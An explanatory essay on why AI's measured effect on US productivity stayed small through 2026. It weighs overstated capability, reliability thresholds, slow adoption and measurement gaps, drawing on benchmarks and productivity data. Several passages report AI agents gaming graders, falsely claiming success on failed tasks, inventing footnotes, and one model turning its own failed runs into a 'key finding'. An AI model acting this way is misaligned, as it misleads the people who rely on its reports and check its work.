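# How to tell why AI's measured economic impact has been small

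## What needs explaining, and the four candidate explanations

Artificial intelligence (AI) improved very fast between 2023 and 2026, but the gains from using it barely showed in US economic statistics. Economists offer four main explanations: AI can do less real work than its test results suggest, it is not yet reliable enough for people to delegate work to it, firms take years to adopt a new technology and reorganize around it, or the statistics miss gains that already exist. Each explanation leads to a different forecast, but most of the familiar figures fit all four.

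In the third quarter of 2026, US businesses outside farming produced 2.1% more per hour of work than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) release *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Productivity growth within the quarter was 3.6% at an annual rate, meaning the growth that would result if that pace lasted a year. On the same basis, output rose 3.7% and hours only 0.1%, according to the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces, grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). That figure was revised up from 3.4% three weeks after the productivity release, so BLS may well raise the 3.6% too.

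About a quarter of firms use AI. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that the share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, based on the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which is run every two weeks. Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) uses the same survey to calculate a share of about 41% among firms with 250 or more employees.

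AI's achievements look much larger than that. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), cites the recent apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, and coding tools that speed up AI research itself. According to *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), the length of software task that the best models complete half the time has been doubling every several months. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, by Alex Imas, describes a Swedish trial with 105,934 women in which AI support cut the work of reading breast scans by 44% while detected cancers rose by 29%.

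### Building AI and using AI

Labor productivity is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked. BLS divides an index of real output by an index of the hours of everyone at work, including owners and unpaid family members, as BLS's *Productivity up 2.2 percent from second quarter 2025 to second quarter 2026* (2026) explains. The number goes up when people find better ways of working, but it also goes up when they simply have more equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of combined inputs, chiefly labor and capital, so it leaves the extra equipment out. Setting aside changes in workers' skills, the two fit together like this:

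growth in output per hour = growth in TFP + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour)

Labor's share of output was 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947, which leaves about 47% for capital. Giving each worker 2% more capital would therefore raise output per hour by about 0.9%, even if working methods did not improve.

This matters because so much AI spending goes to capital. A data center adds to GDP in the year it is built, whether or not its computers ever do anything useful. The effect in question is the change in output when an insurer, a hospital or a software firm uses AI to do its work. The GDP figure of 4.3% is mostly evidence about building. Brown attributes the upward revision to the AI buildout, software investment and consumer spending.

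Estimates of the building effect range from about a third to a half of US growth, mainly because they treat imports differently. GDP counts only domestic production, so an imported server is added as investment and then subtracted as an import. Federal Reserve economists estimate that the effect contributed about 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% growth in the first quarter of 2026, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). The forecasting firm Oxford Economics also estimates a third, according to PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026). The ING economist James Knightley estimates 50.2% of growth over the year to the second quarter, but he doesn't subtract imports.

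None of these measures what would have happened without AI. Rising share prices have made households richer, and they spend some of that wealth. Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* cites an estimate that higher wealth accounted for about half of consumption growth in 2025. But Michael Feroli of JPMorgan Chase told the Wall Street Journal that the AI boom may be squeezing out other activity, since the land and builders could have been used elsewhere.

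### How large an effect to expect

Whether the effect of using AI is surprisingly small depends on how large it should have been. The usual starting point is a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. In an economy where markets work reasonably well, and for changes that are not too large, it implies roughly:

gain in TFP = share of total costs in the affected tasks × proportional saving on those tasks

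Suppose AI affects tasks that make up 15% of costs and cuts the cost of doing them by 20%. The economy can then produce the same output with 3% fewer inputs (0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03). This is a one-time gain in the level of productivity. Spread evenly over ten years, it adds 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. Spread evenly over four years, it adds 0.75 points a year. Adoption tends to start slowly, so the first years would get less than an even share.

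The formula also shows why a very capable AI system can have a modest effect. Even if AI did those same tasks for free, the other 85% of costs would remain, so output could rise by at most about 18%.

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, expects AI to raise US productivity by only 0.71% over ten years, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). His estimate is low mainly because he puts exposure, the first term, at about 5% of output. He thinks AI learns tasks with a clear measure of success, such as computing a tax return, but not tasks that depend heavily on context, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class. Dividing 0.71 by 5 gives an implied saving of about 14%. The bank Goldman Sachs projects 1.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year for a decade, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries,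 projects about 0.5. The table puts these forecasts on one scale. Its inputs for the OECD and Goldman Sachs are only examples that would produce their totals. The comparison is also loose because some forecasts are for TFP and others are for output per hour.

| Case | Share of costs affected | Saving on them | Gain after ten years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 5% | 14% (implied) | 0.7% | 0.07 |
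| Illustration above | 15% | 20% | 3% | 0.3 |
| OECD | e.g. 25% | e.g. 20% | about 5% | 0.5 |
| Goldman Sachs | e.g. 50% | e.g. 30% | about 15% | 1.5 |

The highest growth forecasts do not fit in the table. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia has scenarios in which GDP grows by 18% a year, and a one-time saving on existing tasks cannot sustain that rate. Such forecasts depend on AI taking over research as well, so that the number of researchers grows with the supply of computers instead of the population, and new ideas arrive faster and faster.

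So whether AI's impact counts as "muted" depends on the benchmark. Acemoglu's estimates imply that four years of AI should have added less than 0.3% in total, which is too little to expect to detect. Goldman Sachs's imply a total near 6% by now if its ten-year forecast period began in 2023, and that would be very hard to miss. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, uses the late 1990s and early 2000s as the benchmark, when output per hour grew by roughly 3% a year, and doubts that AI will match even that.

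Actual use makes the small end of the range more plausible for the years up to 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, who used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If the whole workforce did the same, that would be under 4% of a 40-hour week. Saving 20% of that time would free about 0.75% of the week, or 0.25 points a year over three years. Nine in ten of the executives reported no effect on productivity at their own firm over the past three years, which is roughly what one would expect them to report if the effect were that small.

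It is also about the size of an ordinary revision. In a March 2026 release, BLS initially put productivity growth over the year to the fourth quarter of 2025 at 2.8%. It later cut that figure to 2.5%, as Used Car News reported in *Productivity Increased in Q4*.

### The dispute over the premise

Some economists think the gains already appear in the aggregate figures. Imas had written that they did not, but reversed that view in March 2026, when new data seemed to show them. Imas noted that Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, now agreed with Stanford's Erik Brynjolfsson that the gains were visible. Furman's evidence was that output per hour was 2.2% above the Congressional Budget Office's January 2020 forecast, made just before the pandemic.

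The evidence has weakened somewhat since then. BLS later revised the March data down, and growth over the year has slowed to 2.1%. Timing is also a problem. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. But ChatGPT only came out in November 2022, and Carollo and colleagues conclude that most of the pickup reflects things that came before generative AI. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told the Chinese outlet Yicai that the labor productivity growth of 2024 and 2025 did not come from TFP, and that TFP was falling in the 2026 data (reported in Feng, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*).

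I­n the same article Furman gave a number: AI may have added about 0.5 percentage points in total since 2019. If nearly all of that came after ChatGPT, it is about 0.14 points a year, twice Acemoglu's pace and a tenth of Goldman Sachs's. The two camps are closer than they sound, then. One sees roughly nothing and the other sees about half a percent, and what needs explaining is why the figure is not several times higher. (Furman expects it to become so, with productivity growth rising from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, though not to the 10% that some in Silicon Valley hope for.)

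### The four explanations

**Overstated capability** is the explanation that AI can do much less of the work in real jobs than its test scores suggest. Soto and colleagues note that a strong benchmark result may not carry over to tasks on the job. One reason is that the tests cover occupations unevenly. Imas summarizes a 2025 study by Zora Zhiruo Wang and colleagues, who matched 43 benchmarks for AI agents to US occupations. Computing and mathematical jobs dominate the tests but make up 7.6% of employment, while management gets 1.4% of the coverage and legal work 0.3%. If this explanation is right, the share of costs in Hulten's formula is small and will stay small until the systems change.

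A system may also be able to do a task but not reliably enough to be worth using. The **reliability threshold** is the success rate above which handing a task to AI is worthwhile. If a model succeeds half the time, the standard used for the doubling task lengths above, someone has to check every result and redo half of them. Errors that look right are worse. In a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants, also in Imas's survey, those with GPT-4 worked 25% faster on tasks within the model's abilities, but did 19 percentage points worse than consultants without it on a task beyond them. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the threshold still matters. Even a capable system gets little use below it, and a small improvement that crosses it could change a great deal at once.

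**Diffusion lag** is the time between a technology becoming useful and firms adopting it and reorganizing around it. Under this explanation, AI is already good enough, and the gains will come with time. According to AI Frontiers, electrification took about 40 years and computerization 20. A programmer who writes code twice as fast still waits for reviews and sits in the same meetings, so the firm gains little until it changes how it works. Furman says most firms have not really begun, some have assigned staff to work out what AI is good for and are less productive for now, and perhaps a tenth have figured it out and gained a lot.

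The last possibility, **measurement failure**, is that real gains exist but official statistics do not record them. For many services, statisticians estimate output by adjusting revenue for inflation with a price index, called a deflator. If an accountant uses AI to prepare the same tax returns and halves the fee, revenue halves. Unless the deflator reflects the full price cut, the accountant's output appears to fall even though it has not changed. Most spending on retraining and reorganization does not count as investment, which causes a related problem called the productivity J-curve.

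The boundaries between these explanations are not always clear. A bottleneck counts as diffusion lag if a firm could remove it by reorganizing. If no reorganization can remove it, AI affects less of the work than it seemed to, which is closer to overstated capability.

All four explanations can be partly true, and their effects multiply. Suppose AI can do tasks that make up 40% of costs, it is reliable enough for half of those, and firms have adopted it for a quarter of what remains. It then affects 5% of costs (0.40 × 0.50 × 0.25). If it saves 20% of those costs, the true gain is 1%, and if the statistics capture four fifths of that, the recorded gain is 0.8%. Acemoglu's figure is also 5%, but he derives it from the nature of the tasks, whereas most of the shortfall here comes from reliability and slow adoption, which might both improve quickly. We can't distinguish these cases using the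 total alone.

### What counts as a discriminating observation

To separate the explanations, one needs observations that are much more probable under one than under another. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = probability of the observation under explanation A ÷ probability of the observation under explanation B

The odds of A against B after an observation are the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 3 turns even odds into 3 to 1, which raises the probability of A from 50% to 75% if A and B are the only candidates. A ratio near 1 barely changes the odds, however striking the observation. Productivity growth of 2.1% is little help in choosing among the four explanations, since all of them make such a number about equally likely.

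Health care is a more useful case. AI Frontiers suggests watching whether adoption spreads into heavily regulated sectors, including health care, because it should stall there if rules and liability are holding AI back. In the Census survey, the share of health care and social assistance businesses using AI rose from 18.1% to 27.6% between November 2025 and early October 2026, ending above the average for all firms. If we assume this had a 50% chance of happening if regulation is not the main obstacle and a 20% chance if it is, the odds against regulation being the main obstacle rise by a factor of 2.5, which is a moderate shift.

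But the survey asks about AI in any business function, so a clinic that uses it to write billing letters counts the same as one that uses it to read scans. Regulation barely restricts the use of AI for billing letters, so the 20% should perhaps be 40%, which lowers the ratio to 1.25. Because these probabilities are judgments, it helps to write them down before the data come out. Ratios from separate observations can be multiplied only if the observations are independent given each explanation, so a second survey of the same executives adds little evidence.

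## Telling overstated capability from insufficient reliability

With either overstated capability or insufficient reliability, AI does well on tests but people give it little work. Repeating the same task shows which problem it is. A model that cannot draw a usable floor plan will still fail on the tenth attempt, so checking and retrying won't help. A model that gets it right seven times out of ten can do the job, and it can be useful if an architect checks each plan before sending it to a builder and has the model redo the bad ones.

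### Why test scores run high

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. Its designers want to rerun it quickly whenever a new model comes out, and *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues that this pushes them toward clean tasks with a definite end. They state exactly what the answer should contain and attach every file the task needs, whereas an employee often has to find out what the client wants, who has the data and how the firm did it last time. Designers also prefer answers they can mark quickly, which leaves out a lot of work that people judge by eye.

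Developers can also train models for the test. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to teaching a high school student to the SAT. A related problem appeared in November 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that the model solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

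Overstated capability would keep gains small for many years only if the gap between benchmark and workplace performance keeps growing, or if some kinds of work stay permanently out of reach. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* calls this gap a "messiness tax" and suggests it may be a constant factor. For example, a model that handles four-hour tasks on a benchmark might handle only half-hour tasks in an office. A constant factor delays progress without stopping it. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every six months, an eightfold gap is a delay of three doublings, or a year and a half.

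### Three attempts to test real work

OpenAI built GDPval to test models on tasks closer to actual jobs. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) bases its tasks on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. The tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP, with at least 30 tasks per occupation, and OpenAI published 220 of them. Human experts compare a model's output with a professional's and choose the better one. In October 2025 the best models were approaching the quality of the professionals' work. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.2 matched it shortly afterwards.

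GDPval still tests pieces of a job that an expert has already defined, and it is hard to choose representative pieces. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* gives the example of recreation workers. A camp director may mostly manage activities and equipment rentals, while someone at a city community center may spend far more time on scheduling and paperwork.

The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses whole commissions instead. It contains 240 past projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, in fields including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. Each project comes with the brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The professionals took 28.9 hours on average (median 11.5), and the average project cost $633 (median $200). Three judges compare the AI's version with the professional's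 and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The best AI agent in October 2025, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. (An agent is an AI system that works through many steps using tools such as a browser.) The projects it succeeded on were worth less than average, totaling $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Across all the agents, judges marked 46% of deliverables as poor quality, 36% as incomplete and 18% as containing corrupted files. Some videos ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

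GPT-5.2, which had matched the experts on GDPval, also scored 2.5% on the RLI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Its GDPval result is a clear example of a test score overstating what a model can do.

But RLI scores then rose quickly. Three successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, scored 4.2%, 8.3% and 15.8%. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page listed scores of 17.9% for Fable 5.1, 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2's score equals about 99 of the 240 projects, up from 6 projects thirteen months earlier.

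Some of the early improvement came from a better setup. For its 2026 runs, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a desktop with over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticized the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. A firm could do the same, so this is a fair test of what AI can do, but it makes the 2.5% and 15.8% scores less comparable. The projects also aren't a random sample of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires interacting with a client or team, which would probably have lowered the scores, and back-end programming, which would probably have raised them.

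In February 2026, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried AI on three tasks he picked from his own work, and it failed all of them. Claude Code, a programming agent, rebuilt the web page for an economic model, but many of its predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article with so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser agent, copied an article into a newsletter but made up the footnotes.

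Epoch then turned this into a regular evaluation. Its staff grade the AI's work against a rubric of the criteria they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% means they could hand the task over to the AI. In October 2026, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a failing score, since Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those tasks if a human had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of its runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

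*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models and again found none that met the standard. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% on real work and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, a difference that did not show up in Epoch's index of benchmark results, where the two are roughly level.

Rubric averages can make a model look closer to passing than it is. If a task has ten criteria and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it meets all ten only 14% of the time. With a 65% chance, it meets all ten about 1% of the time.

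### The success rate at which delegation pays

Suppose a job is worth V to a firm and a person can do it, without fail, for w. AI costs c to run and check, and succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the firm loses V and suffers further damage L, such as a refund or a lawsuit. Then:

gain with a person = V − w

expected gain with AI = V − c − (1 − p)(V + L)

AI is the better choice when the expected loss from failures, (1 − p)(V + L), is smaller than the saving on labor, w − c. Rearranging gives the reliability threshold:

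p > 1 − (w − c) ÷ (V + L)

Suppose a person does a task for $100 and an AI does it for $10, so delegating it to the AI saves $90. If a failure costs $900, delegation saves money on average only when the AI succeeds more than 90% of the time. If a failure costs $9,000, the threshold is 99%. A model that improves from 85% to 95% becomes worth using when a failure costs $900 but not when it costs $9,000, even though the two tasks may be equally difficult.

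This assumes that nobody catches the failure in time. Suppose instead that a check catches a share d of failures, and that a person then redoes the job for w. The average cost of a failure falls from V + L to dw + (1 − d)(V + L), which replaces V + L in the formula. With the check still included in the $10, the thresholds are:

| Share of failures caught | Missed failure costs $900 | Missed failure costs $9,000 |
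|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 99% |
| 90% | 50% | 91% |
| 99% | 17% | 52% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

With a perfect check, the threshold is c ÷ w, because a failure wastes only the $10. But good checks can be expensive. If catching 99% of failures raises c from $10 to $60, the threshold for the $9,000 case rises from 52% to 79%. If checking costs as much as doing the job, delegating never saves money. Ho's article came close to this. He gave Claude about forty comments over two rounds, and rewriting the article himself still looked easier.

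Figures from the RLI give a rough break-even success rate for a client who lets the AI try first and hires a freelancer if it fails. Judging a project takes 11.4 minutes, which costs about $4 at the freelancers' average rate of $22 an hour. The Center for AI Safety capped spending at $50 a project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. At those caps, Opus 4.8 would need to succeed on about 9% of projects at the average price of $633 (54 ÷ 633), and it achieved 8.3%. Fable 5 would need about 24% and achieved 15.8%. Fable 5.2 achieved 41.3%, which would be well above break-even if it costs about as much to run as Fable 5.

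The true thresholds may be lower than these caps. But the judges could compare the AI's version with the professional's, which a real client can't do. The threshold also depends on the project's price. For a project at the median price of $200, Fable 5's threshold would be 77%, which no model reaches.

Long jobs are harder because errors compound. If a job has 20 steps and one error ruins the result, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the whole job 82% of the time (0.99^20). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 98% of the time. Without checking, 82% is too low for both jobs above, while 98% is high enough when a failure costs $900 but not when it costs $9,000. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes will do better than this.

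### Time horizons and repeated runs

METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, reports results as time horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task the model is expected to complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human expert. The time horizon describes the task's difficulty, not how long the AI works.

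Requiring more reliability shortens the horizon a lot. As Windows on Theory points out, GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 26 minutes at 80%. METR fits an S-shaped curve to success rates against the logarithm of task length. Extending GPT-5's curve gives a horizon of roughly 10 minutes at 90% and half a minute at 99%, although the 99% figure is too far from the data to take literally.

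This implies a long wait between a model succeeding at a task half the time and being reliable enough to trust with it. To go from 50% to 80% success on a given task, the horizon has to grow about fivefold. That takes around 17 months if horizons double every seven months, or 9 months at the recent pace of tenfold a year that *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports. Reaching 99% takes between two and five years if the curve keeps its shape. So insufficient reliability alone could delay widespread delegation by several years after models first show impressive results.

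There are good reasons to be careful with these numbers. The tasks are mostly software. METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because the people it timed lacked the context of someone who does the job every day. Its original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, so it had to add longer ones as models improved, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities again* cites a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but only as a rough estimate, since there are few very long tasks and many of their human times are guesses. Epoch AI notes that time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than the headline figures.

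If agents failed on the RLI mainly because small errors pile up, longer projects should fail more often. The Center for AI Safety looked for this pattern but found that success rates were flat or rose slightly with the time a professional had needed. Models could not transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours. Human hours are only a rough guide to how many steps an agent takes, but these results suggest that in mid-2026 many failures on the RLI came from missing skills, which is evidence for overstated capability.

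Running the same task several times is a more direct way to tell the two apart. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides reliability into parts, including consistency (whether repeated runs give the same result), robustness (whether performance holds up when conditions change) and predictability (whether the system can recognize when it is likely to fail). It finds that greater capability does not automatically bring greater reliability, so researchers need to measure the two separately.

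A common measure of consistency is the share of tasks a model solves on every one of several attempts. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reports that Fable 5 solves 57.8% of a set of business tasks in all five runs, the highest of 28 models, with Opus 4.8 at 50.1%. A model could get this score by solving the same 57.8% of tasks every time and never solving the others, in which case its failures are gaps in capability. A model with about a 90% chance of solving each task would get nearly the same score (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), but its problem would be reliability, since it can do all of the tasks. The average success rate on a single run would distinguish the two models, because it would be about 58% for the first and 90% for the second. Benchmark publishers could report both figures.

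Predictability matters because it reduces how much people have to check. If an agent flagged its doubtful work, a person could review only that, but someone has to check everything done by an agent that often reports success when it has failed. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, which scores agents on workflows across several business applications, describes an analysis in which an Opus model wrongly reported success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and a Gemini model in 91%.

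Improving an AI that remains unreliable can even reduce output. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models workers who choose how much effort to put in alongside an AI that sometimes fails. If the AI gets better when it works but fails as often as before, workers put in less effort, so their own work makes up for less when it fails. Under some conditions this loss outweighs the direct gain. The result is theoretical, but it shows how scores could rise while productivity stays flat, even if no one has overstated what the AI can do.

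### Which explanation the record favors

If capability is overstated, we should see benchmark scores keep rising while results on real work stall. If reliability is the obstacle, we should see firms hand over one kind of task after another, each fairly suddenly, as AI's success rate passes the threshold for that kind of task. The first should be tasks where errors do little harm or are easy to catch.

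The best score on RLI, which measures performance on real work, rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months. In the latest step, from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, it more than doubled, while the score on OSWorld, a test of computer use, rose from 83.5% to 89.3% in Anthropic's table. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because a score of 83.5% cannot double. Suppose that in October 2025 one had given such a large rise in the RLI score a 10% chance if the gap between performance on tests and on real work was going to last, and a 40% chance if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio against a lasting gap would then be 4, which is substantial but not decisive.

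One objection is that developers now report RLI scores in their launch tables, so they have a reason to train on similar projects. Keeping 230 of the 240 projects private prevents models from memorizing the answers, but it doesn't prevent this kind of training. Epoch's tasks are a useful check because hardly anyone has a reason to train for them, and the results are mixed. The score of Anthropic's best model rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both averaged 65%. If capability is overstated, we would expect results like OpenAI's, where a new model gets top benchmark scores but does no better on real work.

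There is less evidence that people hand tasks to AI once its reliability passes a threshold, but what there is supports the idea. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart in one try most of the time, and Hong and colleagues report that Epoch has partly automated that step in its daily work. That success rate is enough for charts because anyone can see at a glance whether one is wrong. Publishing the newsletter requires higher reliability. During Ho's February trial, the agent's cursor hovered over the publish button, and a click would have sent garbled footnotes to more than ten thousand subscribers.

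This is only one small research group. More broadly, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* cites polling in which people who use AI for work still mostly use it for part of a task. We would expect this if AI were too unreliable for whole tasks, but also if it couldn't do them at all. Checking whether use jumps after model releases is a better test, but it requires records of use over time.

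On balance, overstated capability is the better explanation for 2025, at least for whole projects. An agent that completes 2.5% of commissions and delivers corrupted files has more than a slight reliability problem. That explanation weakened during 2026, and reliability now seems to limit the best models more than capability does on a growing share of computer work. They still can't do other work, including more than half of the RLI's projects and some of the more open-ended tasks at Epoch.

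It is hard to be more precise because checking the work takes effort. Someone who commissions work from a model with a 41% success rate doesn't know which 41% of the work is good. In one RLI project, GPT-5.5 delivered a handsome picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, while the 3D model was crude and misshapen. A client could discover this only by opening the 3D file in the right software. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to do this kind of checking, but the judge overestimated the success rates of two new models by factors of 2.3 and 2.9.

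The problem may get worse as models improve. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. They are probably also harder to catch. If an expert needs nearly as long to check the work as to do it, a model that usually succeeds is worth little more to the firm than one that can't do the job. The firm uses neither, so the two cases look the same in data on use or productivity.

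We could tell overstated capability from insufficient reliability if checking the model's work became easier while the model stayed the same, for instance because a firm introduced better automated tests for its software. If reliability is the obstacle, the firm should start delegating more to the model it already has. If the model can't do the work, easier checks will only reveal its failures sooner.

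## Telling slow adoption from gains the statistics miss

A firm can have capable, reliable AI and still show no gain in its productivity figures. It may not have changed how it works yet, or it may already be getting more done in ways that statisticians don't record. These two explanations are hard to separate because they overlap. When staff spend months redesigning their work, the gains come later, and the statistics don't count the redesign as output.

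### Why adoption takes time

Baily, Byrne and colleagues contrast the light bulb with the electric motor in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025), drawing on a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David. A light bulb is useful as soon as it is installed, but factories had to change before they got the full benefit of the motor. Steam-powered factories ran their machines with belts from a central engine. Replacing the engine with a motor saved some energy. The motor also let owners drop the belts and lay out the factory more flexibly, but that meant replanning the whole site.

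American factories first used electric motors in about 1884. By 1900 motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery, according to BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* Devine (1983) finds that electricity overtook steam by 1920, and that motors reached 78% of capacity in 1929. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* describes 25 years of slow productivity growth after the motor was developed, then ten years of growth at twice that pace from 1915. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Faster growth therefore began 30 to 35 years after factories first used electric motors.

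Computers followed a similar pattern. Productivity grew slowly for 25 years, then faster from 1995 to 2005. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, count about 13 years from that remark until economists agreed that computers were contributing a lot to growth.

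Part of that delay, the most famous example of its kind, came from the statistics. In 1996, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, changed how it adds up quantities so that the totals would capture the shift toward computers. It did not count software as investment until 1999. Also, much of the contribution economists eventually found came from making computers and investing in them. They found only limited evidence of wider spillovers from using them.

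AI requires similar changes. In an August 2026 brief for the Economic Innovation Group, the Chicago economist Chad Syverson lists training workers, restructuring organizations and designing new processes. Managers also have to find a worthwhile use for AI. When a 2021 Census survey asked US plant managers what was preventing or delaying AI use, 43% named cost, 28% difficulty finding a use for it and 12% a lack of expertise. The 28% may include both managers who overlooked a good use and managers who were right that there wasn't one.

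Regulation and liability cause a different kind of delay. A rule may require a licensed person to approve every decision, or a firm may hold back because it doesn't know who would pay for a mistake. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, point out that required checks and human oversight can limit the labor that AI saves. A new law or court ruling can remove this kind of obstacle in a day, so its effects should be easier to date than those of gradual reorganization. Only about 1% of the plant managers named uncertainty about regulation or industry standards, but that result may not hold for hospitals or law firms.

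### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, show how this kind of reorganization distorts productivity figures. If a firm pays staff to build an office, statisticians count the office as output, but if it pays staff to redesign the organization, statisticians count the wages as a cost and usually don't count the new organization as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first. Later, when the firm uses its new organization to produce more, statisticians don't count it as an input because they never counted it as an asset, so measured TFP growth is too high. On a graph, the dip and later rise look like a J.

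A hypothetical firm's only input is its ten staff, who each cost $100,000 a year and together sell $1,000,000 of services. Two of them spend a year redesigning the work around AI instead of serving customers. The next year all ten serve customers again, and the new process raises sales to $1,060,000. If we value the process at its $200,000 cost and assume that such an asset has to earn 20% a year to cover wear and a normal return, it contributes $40,000 of input a year.

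| | Before | Redesign year | Next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services sold | $1,000,000 | $800,000 | $1,060,000 |
| New process built (not counted) | $0 | $200,000 | $0 |
| Input from the new process (not counted) | $0 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Recorded TFP | 100 | 80 | 106 |
| True TFP | 100 | 100 | 102 |

In the redesign year, recorded TFP falls by 20%, although the staff produce as much as before if we count the new process as output. The next year, recorded TFP is 6% above its starting level, but about two thirds of that gain is an ordinary return on the $200,000. The remaining 2% or so is a true gain in TFP (1,060 ÷ 1,040). Output per worker really is 6% higher, so only TFP is overstated at this stage.

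A simplified version of the correction is:

true TFP growth − recorded TFP growth ≈ (rise in uncounted investment ÷ output) − (rise in input from uncounted assets ÷ total inputs)

This gives 20 points for the redesign year, since uncounted investment rises from zero to 20% of output. It gives −24 points for the next year, measured against the firm's original output. Of that, −20 is because the redesign has stopped and −4 is because the process is now in use.

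The J-curve is thus both a lag and a measurement error. During the redesign year customers get less than before, and better statistics would not change that. But the statistics also miss an asset that will be useful later if the redesign works. If it fails, the firm has wasted $200,000 and the recorded fall in productivity was correct.

The formula also limits how much growth the J-curve can hide. Only a *rise* in uncounted investment lowers measured growth. If the firm kept two people on redesign work every year, recorded productivity would drop once and then stop falling. To hide one percentage point of growth a year for three years, uncounted investment across the economy would have to rise by about 3% of output. Labor receives about 53% of output, so if the added investment were all staff time, it would take up nearly 6% of paid hours, or more than two hours per worker per week. That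 is more than the 1.5 hours a week that executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues spend using AI. A rise of half an hour a week over the three years is more plausible, and would hide about 0.2 points of growth a year.

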